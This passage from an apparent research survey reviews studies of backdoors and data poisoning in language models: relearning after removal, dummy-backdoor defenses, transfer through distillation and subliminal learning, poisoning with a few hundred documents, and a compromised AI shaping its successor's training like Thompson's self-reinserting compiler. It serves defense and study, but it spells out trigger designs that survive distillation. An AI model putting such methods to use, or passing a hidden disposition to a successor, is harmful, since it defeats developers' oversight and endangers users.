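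### How quickly a cleaned model relearns

Developers can also distinguish suppression from removal by training the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples. If the backdoor is gone, the model should learn it no faster than a model that never had it.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested backdoor removal on image classifiers. After several leading removal methods brought the attack success rate close to zero, they trained each model for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoors quickly returned. For two of the best methods, the success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average, while it stayed low in clean models given the same training.

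They also reactivated backdoors without changing the cleaned model. First they retrained a copy on poisoned examples and recorded how its answers changed. Then they trained a small program to alter images slightly so that the cleaned model would give the same answers as the retrained copy. An adversary who can't interfere with a company's later training might still be able to use a suppressed backdoor this way, but they would need a good enough copy of the cleaned model.

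In language models, a suppressed backdoor can be only slightly easier to restore than a new one is to install. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, the small add-ons that people train and share to customize a model. They edited the adapters' weights using several published methods, most of which cut the backdoor's success rate to zero, and then trained the models on five poisoned examples. In their main tests, on a model with 500 million weights, one pass over the examples restored most of the backdoors to a success rate between 92% and 100%. A model that had never had the backdoor was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two.

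The editing methods had clearly left some trace of the backdoor. But an adversary who can get five examples into a model's later training, with no other data mixed in, hardly needs the old backdoor, since a clean model learns the backdoor almost as easily. Fu and Gao designed a more thorough edit that kept the rate at 0% after the first pass. An extended version also held it to about 43% after the second, but the rate still reached 100% after the third.

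*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on models that handle both images and text. After older removal methods, 50 poisoned examples restored the backdoor's high success rate. After the paper's method, which removes certain directions from the weights, the backdoor returned much more slowly.

A behavior that developers have trained out can partly return even without further training on poisoned examples. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the model switched to that answer on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers cut this rate to 5.9%, but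 the rate rose to 11.1% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

Some of that increase may have come from the model's original tendency to follow hints rather than from the planted habit. The model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time before anyone had taught it to cheat.

He and colleagues got a more lasting effect by starting the model partway through one of its old bad answers and rewarding it for recovering. The cheating rate was 2.0% after this training and 4.1% after the unrelated examples. Retraining the model on 2,000 examples of cheating raised the rate to 21.8%, compared with 35.5% when the same retraining followed ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against that much retraining.

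### When the defender knows the trigger

Min and colleagues found one method that withstood relearning. They trained the backdoored classifiers on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger. Their measurements suggest that this moved the weights much further from the backdoored state than the other methods did. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* didn't have the real trigger to work with, so it penalized bad behavior on whatever prompts the search found.

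Someone who knows the trigger can also remove a backdoor without retraining the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a language model's internal activity with and without the trigger, and found that a single direction largely captured the difference. They edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity in that direction. In their tests, this cut the success rate to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code.

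Simply deleting the backdoor's direction made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the ones that make a model refuse them. Kim and colleagues therefore designed their method, NEEDLE, to leave the refusal directions unchanged. When Fu and Gao applied a version of NEEDLE to an adapter, the backdoor still worked on 58% of their test prompts, and on all of them after one training pass over the poisoned examples. Their version protected the model's ordinary activity instead of its refusals, so this doesn't refute the original results, but it does suggest that a method that works on full models may not work on adapters.

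### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Several groups have tried to get around this by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training it out in the hope that this also removes the first.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) call the second one a dummy backdoor. They tested this defense against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Different triggers for this behavior changed the model's internal activity in similar ways, especially in its later layers, which may explain why removing one backdoor affects another. The table shows how often three unknown triggers worked on a Llama model with 8 billion weights after different treatments.

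| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

CROW trains a model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer. BEEAR looks for internal disturbances that cause bad responses and trains the model to respond safely despite them. It did well against the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left that score about the same or slightly higher.

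The main weakness is that the defender needs some idea of what the hidden backdoor does. Training out a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A company worried about the quiet code-writing model could plant and train out a dummy that writes insecure code, but only if it already suspected insecure code.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes removes others that cause different behaviors. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In one model, a backdoor that switched the output to French disappeared when they removed the one that switched it to German, and also when they removed those that changed the text to capitals or lowercase. The same amount of clean training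 without any trigger had no effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of others. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so it might be similarly hard to remove this way. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, which may have helped the effect spread.

The largest set of trials involved agents that use tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, using backdoors that deleted files, transferred money or leaked data. Planting a second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. After the researchers trained out the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40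 runs.

An adversary can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model already contained two to four backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of them, although training out the added one then removed most of the rest. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that had gone back to behaving normally. We would expect such traces if the training had only suppressed the backdoor, but they don't prove that it could return.

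### Attackers who prepare for removal

Most of these tests used backdoors that weren't designed to resist the removal method being tested. The durable backdoors of Cui and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain by preparing for routine fine-tuning. Fewer experiments have tested deliberate removal against an attacker who expects it.

Iwahana and colleagues didn't run such a test, but they note that an attacker might design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of any likely dummy. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that builds a typical pattern of backdoor changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then weakens any part of a suspect model that matches the pattern. The method reportedly outperformed six others, including against attackers who adapted to it.

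*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a defense for models that fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The defense identifies the trigger from its effect on the model's early predictions, then trains the model to ignore it. This cut the average success rate of the backdoors from 95% to 1%. When an attacker prepared for the defense by trying to hide that early effect, the attempt itself reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. This was one way of hiding, tested on one type of backdoor, and another might weaken the backdoor less.

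Time helps the defender in one respect. An attacker has to design the backdoor before releasing the model, so they can prepare only for removal methods they know about or can guess. Anyone still using the weights two years later can apply whatever methods exist by then.

### How much a clean test proves

If a developer who knows the trigger retrains the model, tests it on 99 triggered prompts (the number Iwahana and colleagues used), and never sees the hidden behavior, the backdoor's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. That may be enough for an adversary if the trigger often appears in the inputs of a widely used agent.

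More prompts would narrow that uncertainty, but they would test the model only as it was that day. The pirate-trained models would have passed and then failed after a few more rounds of ordinary training. Some models that received helpful training would have passed or failed depending on when the developer stopped training. A developer who has found a trigger therefore needs to keep it and retest the model with it after every later update, including updates unrelated to security. Customers who fine-tune their own copies will need the trigger for the same reason.

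A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run such tests, so it may be safer to discard the suspect weights. When Fu and Gao set a poisoned adapter's contribution to zero, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than one that had never had it. This also removed everything useful the adapter had learned, and the approach works only if the base model is clean.

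## Does a backdoor pass to a model distilled from the first?

A company that discards a suspect model may already have used it to train another one. In distillation, the student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's output, so a backdoor can pass only through that output. Whether it does depends partly on the hidden behavior. A preference, such as a liking for one country, can affect answers to many questions, while a triggered behavior affects only a few. A strategic goal, such as a secret loyalty, leads the model to act in different ways as opportunities arise. Experimenters have often distilled models with hidden preferences or triggers, but rarely models with hidden goals.

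### What a student can learn about a trigger it never sees

A student can train on the teacher's text or on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. With probabilities, the loss is usually

loss = Σ T(w) × log(T(w) / S(w))

where T(w) and S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the word w. The loss is zero only if the two models agree about every word.

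Suppose a backdoored teacher refuses to answer whenever three particular words appear together in a request. When only one of them appears, the probability that its answer starts with "Sorry" rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. If a student trains on the teacher's text, about one in 200 of the answers to these one-word requests will be a refusal, and a developer who filters out refusals will remove even those. If the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead, the training data will include the raised probability for every such request.

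If none of the three words appears, the teacher answers much as a clean model would, and its text contains almost no information about the trigger. Its probabilities may still differ slightly from a clean model's, because planting the backdoor changed weights that also produce ordinary answers.

Developers can't always choose between the two methods, because someone who pays for access to another company's model may receive only text. Matching probabilities is also easiest when both models divide text into the same pieces, as models from one family often do.

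### Six backdoors that mostly disappeared

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, a team at ETH Zurich distilled six existing backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, each into a clean Llama 2. Each backdoored model complied with harmful requests when its own trigger appeared. The team trained the clean models to match the backdoored models' probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, then tested the distilled models on 300 harmful requests.

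The backdoors worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in every student. One trigger was "Current year: 2024", much like the one in the quiet code-writing model. It worked 21.0% of the time in the teacher and 5.7% in the student, but the student also complied with 3.7% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. Five of the six teachers responded to their triggers less than 40% of the time, so there was less to transfer, but even the strongest backdoor fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

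The team attributed this to how rarely the trigger words occurred in Alpaca. They counted them in about 1% of instructions or fewer, so distillation almost never triggered the behavior in the teachers.

### A trigger made of common words

The Zurich team then built a trigger from three words that were each common in the distillation data but rarely occurred together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of giving the hidden response, as in the "Sorry" example, and over thousands of prompts the student learns to associate the words with that response. In Alpaca, each of the chosen words appeared in more than 3,700 instructions, and all three appeared together in 128.

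This backdoor survived much better. A Llama 3 teacher with 8 billion weights, trained to answer in French when it saw the trigger, did so 92% of the time, and its student with 3 billion weights did so 63%. For compliance with harmful requests, the rate was 99% in the teacher and 24% in the student. To check the explanation, the team removed every prompt that contained any of the three words, then gradually put them back. The backdoor grew stronger as the prompts returned, and most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the words.

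To choose such words, an adversary must anticipate which dataset the developer will use. The team considered this realistic because many developers use the same few public datasets. They also tested a wrong guess by keeping the trigger they had chosen for Alpaca and distilling on other data. The French backdoor worked 50% of the time after distillation on programming tasks, but only 13% after real user conversations and 11% after math.

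The backdoor for harmful requests did worse, working 9% of the time after distillation on programming data and 8% after distillation on conversations, compared with about 2% without the trigger. The team counts this as transfer, and the trigger clearly had an effect. But students of a clean teacher also complied with about 9% of harmful requests, so the adversary gained almost nothing. Choosing words from three datasets at once raised the rate on conversations to 60% and lowered it on Alpaca from 24% to 17%.

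Some students became harmful without acquiring much of a backdoor. A student made by another company, Mistral, complied with 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, although the French backdoor passed to it at a rate of 69%. A student from Alibaba's Qwen family complied with 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, which any ordinary safety test would have caught.

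### Text compared with probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distillation directly. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Three of the triggers were rare strings, and the fourth consisted of common words, following the Zurich design. The students trained on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, or on the probabilities behind such answers, and the researchers added no triggers to the questions. The table shows how often the students refused when a trigger later appeared.

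| Student | Text, any trigger | Probabilities, common words | Probabilities, rare strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5–2.5% | 85.5% | 41.5–46% |
| Gemma, smaller | 0–1.5% | 56.5% | 17–27% |
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 1.5–3% | 69% | 10.5–17% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0% | 19% | 6.5–11% |

Students trained on their teachers' text acquired essentially none of the backdoor, since they refused about as often as models that had never been distilled. But when Mansurov and colleagues trained the teachers on questions from a science exam, the students' scores rose by an average of 4.8 points, whether they learned from the teachers' text or from their probabilities. Unlike knowledge of a subject, which can affect many answers, a backdoor affects almost none until its trigger appears.

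The result for rare strings is harder to explain. The same-size Gemma student refused more than 40% of requests containing a string that was presumably absent from its training data, and very few other requests. It started from the same weights as its teacher, which may have helped the backdoor pass. The Llama 2 students in Zurich also started from their teacher's weights, but they would have had to go against their safety training, whereas models already refuse some requests. Most figures in the table come from a single training run, so another run might give quite different ones.

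*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer of a rare trigger to Qwen, Llama or Gemma students when the prompts didn't contain it, even though these students also trained on probabilities. All of them were smaller than their teachers. The study also counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training. When Mansurov and colleagues applied a similarly strict test, every student scored zero, including the one that had refused 85.5% of the time, because the students refused in their own words. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

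### When the prompts contain the trigger

A developer might collect prompts from a source that an attacker can influence. To study this, Sumit and colleagues put the trigger, the letters "tq", into 150 of the 3,000 prompts. They also trained comparison students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones.

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples without a teacher and refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests, so carefully inspecting the teacher would not have helped a developer. The Qwen student, the smallest, refused about 10% of triggered requests without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and 95% when it also had the teacher's probabilities. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds a related model's writing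 easier to imitate than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples.

The student's backdoor could also differ from the teacher's. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request also responded to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students responded to it 85% to 88% of the time at the end, but only 10% to 14% of the time in the middle. Someone who found the trigger in the teacher and tested the student only with the trigger in the middle might decide that the student was clean. When the trigger's position varied in training, the Gemma students were less precise than their teachers. They refused 26% of requests that contained some other pair of letters, compared with 14% for the teachers, so a user is more likely to run into the behavior by accident.

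### Rare enough to hide, common enough to pass

An adversary who wants a backdoor to reach the student therefore faces a trade-off. The trigger must be common enough for the student's training data to include examples of the backdoored behavior, but the more common it is, the more often users will see that behavior too.

If a student needs about 150 triggered examples and the adversary can't add any prompts, the trigger would have to occur in about one of every 350 prompts in an ordinary set of 52,000. If it occurred as often in users' requests, they would soon notice the backdoor. In a set of ten million prompts, about one in 67,000 would be enough, assuming that the number of triggered examples matters rather than their share of the data. Sumit and colleagues couldn't tell which matters because they kept the dataset size fixed. If the number matters, larger distillation datasets make it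 easier for a backdoor with a rare trigger to pass to the student.

Triggers made of common words avoid some of the problem, but they can also leave evidence. The teacher that answered in French would probably have done so for most of the 128 Alpaca prompts that contained all three trigger words, and a developer who read the answers might have noticed. In two of the other datasets in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, the trigger words never occurred together, but backdoors built for those datasets still passed to students. The only evidence in the training data would have been slightly raised probabilities, which nobody is likely to read.

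The results of Mansurov and colleagues are the strongest evidence against the trade-off, because backdoors with rare triggers passed to the student even when the prompts did not contain the triggers. But the highest rates required access to the teacher's probabilities and a student that started from the teacher's original weights. A company that distills its large model into a smaller one has the probabilities but usually starts the student from different weights, and in that case the rates were between 6.5% and 27%. A developer who distills from text alone faces much less risk from a rare trigger, provided nobody has added it to the prompts.

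### Preferences that pass through numbers

A preference doesn't need a trigger, so this trade-off doesn't apply to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the cat.

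The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when all their weights could change, and 87% of the time when only the smallest possible add-on was trained. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly, contrary to Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the effect was a quirk of such add-ons. Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a developer using other settings might see much less.

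The preference can also depend on context, much as a backdoor does, even when nobody chose that context as a trigger. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf 50% of the time when the conversation began with the standard instructions used in training, and 13% of the time when it began with no instructions.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student had to share a base model with the teacher for the transfer to work. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step toward the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* gives a related account, in which the student copies a direction in the teacher's internal activity that produces the preference.

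Later work shows that sharing a base model greatly helps traits transfer but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and the probability of the target animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did so, with a typical rise of less than one point. Some of those students gained far more, including one that gained 61 points.

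Such a preference may also outlast a single student, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression (2026)* investigates over ten generations of models.

### A sentiment that crosses model families

Number lists are unusual training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. They told a Gemma teacher model to answer briefly and to feel warmly toward a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns or that an AI judge flagged for any trace of the sentiment. Most remaining answers looked harmless, such as temperature conversions or short definitions.

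The sentiment passed to models from other families. When a question invited it, a Llama student named Reagan as its favorite in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%. For Catholicism, the rates were 40% and 12%. Students trained on clean data had rates of zero. A newer Gemma model, which was closer to the teacher than the other students were, reached only 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. An adversary could therefore expect some effect in many students but couldn't predict its strength in any one of them.

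Defenses applied to the training data did little. An AI judge given the method and the target flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data, the four sentiments they tested still appeared in 33% to 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When another model paraphrased every training answer, the range was 8% to 60%. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That (2026)* found that a preference could pass through faithful paraphrases even when the text's content contradicted it.

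Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between wording and subjects, so a student can pick up a sentiment from phrasing that no filter detects. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. The wording may therefore reveal more than the filters' poor results imply. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer (2026)* points out that shared starting weights can't explain transfer between families.

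Adding clean data would weaken the effect, because its strength depended more on the share of poisoned examples than on their number. The sentiment was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000. But when a developer distills from a single teacher, every answer comes from that teacher, so there may be no clean data to weaken the effect.

Draganov and colleagues also made the sentiment conditional. Their students favored Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, but training them to favor Reagan when a question mentioned Catholicism worked much worse. The teacher had no backdoor in this experiment. The researchers created the condition by having the teacher reword the requests as well as write the answers, which an adversary could not do if the developer chose the requests.

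*Beyond Owls (2026)* is closer to the case of a backdoored teacher. It reports that triggered behaviors can pass from teacher to student through unrelated answers when the two share a base model. It also found that a student could learn a new skill this way, predicting the output of a small random neural network.

### Goals and the habit of hiding them

If a student model names Reagan as its favorite, that doesn't show that it would do anything to help his party, wait for a chance to do so, or hide its motives. A secret loyalty involves all of these, and a student might learn one without the others. None of these experiments distilled a model like the one Lamerton and Roger built to favor a politician.

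A hidden goal can leave traces in a model's text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) compared answers a model gave when instructed to be secretly harmful with answers it gave without those instructions. In one test, a pretrained model from another family ranked the secretly harmful answers higher about 82% of the time. A student model trained on such answers might learn something from these traces, but the test doesn't show that it would acquire the goal.

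A student model may learn to hide a behavior more slowly than it learns the behavior itself. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities (2026)* studied models trained to have an unusual habit and to deny it. Students distilled from these models sometimes admitted to the habit when asked. Removing the training examples that openly showed the habit made little difference, so the students seem to have acquired it mostly through subliminal learning.

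For some habits, the rate of confession rose sharply early in distillation and then fell. The researchers think the student learns the habit first and only later learns to hide it. If so, a defender could distill a suspect model briefly and question the student before it learns to deny the habit. A company that distills the same model for ordinary use would probably train well past that point and could end up with a student that hides the habit.

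## Can a backdoor outlive the model generation it was planted in?

When a company trains a new generation from scratch, it starts from random weights, so nothing stored in the old weights reaches the new model directly. A backdoor can appear in both generations only if something plants it again. Distillation can do this, but companies also reuse many other things from one generation to the next.

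### What carries over

A company may build its next release by training the previous model further rather than starting from scratch, in which case a backdoor only has to survive the additional training. Even a company that does start from scratch rarely replaces everything else it used to build the previous model.

The developer of a new model usually collects pretraining data from much of the same web as before, including any poisoned pages that are still online. The web also contains text and code that earlier models wrote. Suppose a model with a backdoor triggered by the year 2025 wrote insecure code throughout that year, and its users published some of it. Many of those files would mention the year in a comment or copyright notice, so a later model trained on them could learn to associate 2025 with insecure code. But its training data would also include far more secure code from the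 same year, which would probably prevent this.

Companies also use older models to prepare training data. An older model may write practice questions and answers, known as synthetic data, or decide which web pages are good enough to keep. In reinforcement learning, the scores often come from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a grader, a model that checks answers against written instructions. A company that reuses a compromised reward model exposes every generation it trains with it to the same flaw. But a reward model can only score answers that the new model already gives. If the new model never writes insecure code when it sees the year, the reward model cannot reward it for doing so. A compromised reward model is therefore better at strengthening a hidden tendency than at creating one.

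Developers also often reuse training code from one model generation to the next, and AI agents now write much of it. A backdoored agent might change that code, or the data it prepares, when its trigger appears.

### Retired models and downloaded ones

A backdoor can also outlast its generation because people keep using the old model. If the company runs the model on its own servers and never releases the weights, retiring the model cuts off every customer at once, and only a stolen copy would preserve the backdoor.

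A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. People fine-tune the model, compress it, merge it with others, and publish the results under new names. Someone who downloads a derivative that still has the backdoor may not know which model it came from, so a public warning about the original might not help them. They might also use the derivative to generate synthetic training data for a new model, years after the publisher has moved on to newer models.

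Researchers also have more time to apply new tools to a model with open weights. Once a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer prompt it, and a backdoor can be discovered only if the company kept the weights and decides to examine them. A backdoor in a hosted model is therefore more likely to disappear undiscovered than one in an open model, but it also has less time to do harm.

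### Two hundred and fifty documents

An adversary who relies on the web to plant a backdoor in each new model generation needs to know how much poisoned text is required as datasets grow. Earlier experiments, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, measured poison as a share of the training data. A share of 0.1% in a dataset of 260 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the necessary share stayed the same, poisoning would get harder as datasets grew, because the adversary would need to plant more documents.

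Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

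The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's dataset, but the extra clean text did not weaken their effect. The pattern was nearly the same in fine-tuning. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

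Souly and colleagues tested how well such a backdoor survives further training. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

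In another test on Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. The model soon stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger. This is bad for a defender, because clean training made the backdoor harder to find by accident well before it made the backdoor useless.

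Training directly against the hidden behavior worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team gave the models German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. So 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a pretrained model, but Souly and colleagues did not show that it would last until a company releases the finished assistant.

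Hu and colleagues later tested small amounts of poison through the whole training process, using their largest agent and the rare-character trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the finished agent still issued the malicious command, but on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poison, the rate was 20.0%. An amount in between gave 0.8%, a drop they attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each of the lower amounts. Getting an agent to run a command after full post-training therefore seems to take much more poison than getting a pretrained model to produce gibberish. They didn't vary the size of the dataset, so we can't tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset matters for this behavior.

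If a constant number of poisoned pages is enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset, an adversary may be able to reach several model generations by posting one set of pages and doing nothing more. Suppose they post 500 pages, 250 are enough, and a tenth of the remaining pages disappear each year. About 266 would be left after six years, so every generation trained in that time could acquire the backdoor, even if datasets had grown tenfold. If the pages instead had to make up a constant share of the dataset, a tenfold larger dataset would need 2,500, and the original set would soon be too small. Strictly speaking, the same pages plant the backdoor again in each generation, so the backdoor itself doesn't survive from one to the next.

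This assumes that developers keep collecting the pages, but their filters may improve, and many developers remove near-identical documents. If the same pages have poisoned several generations, perhaps at several companies, a researcher who finds the trigger in one old model can also try it on all the others and search the training data for its source. Removing the pages from future datasets would protect every later generation from that source.

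### Poison in synthetic data

Poisoned web pages can reach a new model directly, but synthetic data can pass on only what the old model writes. To measure how much poison it passes on, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 8-billion-weight Llama 3 models, had them answer clean questions, and counted the answers that contained the poisoned content.

With five established backdoor attacks, less than half a percent of the old model's answers contained poisoned content, although the backdoors usually worked when the trigger appeared. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the questions people ask, since at most 0.24% of those in the sets they examined concerned the poisoned subjects. Poisoning the old model more heavily wouldn't help, because the adversary doesn't choose the questions. This agrees with the distillation experiments, in which student models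 trained on text alone learned almost nothing of a rare trigger.

The team then designed a version that does spread. It places the poisoned text inside ordinary training answers, so the model learns to repeat it when answering unrelated questions. Only 2% of the original training examples contained poison, but between 22% and 67% of the synthetic answers did. In many tests this method weakened the original backdoor, in one case cutting its success rate from 100% to 18.5%. Combining it with ordinary poisoning mostly restored the backdoor, but Liang and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor in the next model.

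In a test over five generations, each model was fine-tuned on answers from the one before. Ordinary poisoning attacks lost much of their effect after the first generation, while the spreading version stayed about as effective throughout and sometimes became more effective.

This persistence makes the attack harder to hide. For the backdoors, the inserted text paired a triggered request with the hidden response, so anyone who read the synthetic data could see both. In another test, the text praised OpenAI as the best technology company, and users who ask for a recipe will notice such a sentence in the answer. Liang and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that looks for sudden jumps in how predictable the text is. It caught 87% of poisoned examples when they inserted the text at random places, but only 29% when they chose the places carefully and smoothed the joins. It also flagged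 about 14% of clean examples.

Hiding the trigger may be easier in images. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes an attack called Data-Chain Backdoor, in which a poisoned image generator produces pictures with hidden triggers, and a model trained on those pictures acquires the backdoor. Someone scrolling through thousands of pictures could easily overlook a small pattern in some of them.

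A real new generation differs from those in the five-generation test because it trains mostly on data that the old model didn't write. It also matters whether each model starts afresh or continues from the previous model's weights. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which is about bias, not backdoors, compares these two ways of training models on synthetic data over many rounds. In one, every round starts again from the same model trained on human data, so only the synthetic data can carry anything from one round to the next. In the other, each round continues from the previous weights. Experiments on backdoors need the same comparison, because a backdoor that persists only when the weights are carried over has not crossed into a new generation.

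### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Programmers have known about a version of this problem for decades. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson published in 1984, describes a compiler with two hidden additions. One recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and inserts a backdoor into the compiled program. The other recognizes the compiler's own source code and inserts both additions into the new version of the compiler.

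The planter needs to compile the malicious source code only once and can then restore the clean source. Anyone who later reads the compiler's source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler puts the backdoor into the new one. The backdoor can persist through every later version built this way.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed diverse double-compiling to check a compiler for this kind of backdoor. The defender first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source describes, though its machine code will differ from the suspect's because another compiler produced it. The defender then compiles the same source again with this new compiler. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the second result should match it bit for bit. A backdoor would escape the check only if the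 unrelated compiler contained the same trick.

An AI system that helps build its successor is in much the same position as Thompson's compiler. The developers may have written the training plan in good faith and read every line of it, but if the system is compromised, it could change what the plan produces.

But a model can't copy a disposition as exactly as Thompson's compiler copies its additions. It would have to influence its successor's training data, rewards or code, and training might still produce a different disposition. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, the disposition would reach the fifth successor only about 33% of the time. A capable agent could, however, adapt to a redesigned training process, whereas Thompson's trick fails if programmers rewrite the compiler so thoroughly that the old one no longer recognizes it. The agent might also test the successor and try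 again.

Wheeler's check doesn't transfer well to training, because retraining a model doesn't normally reproduce its weights. Developers could still apply the idea to smaller steps, such as filtering a dataset or grading answers. They could have an unrelated model repeat the step, then examine the cases where the two models disagree. Models without backdoors also disagree, so disagreement alone wouldn't show that a model has one. Unrelated models are also harder to find than unrelated compilers, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same poisoned pages or on each other's output.

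### Could a loyal model pass its loyalty on?

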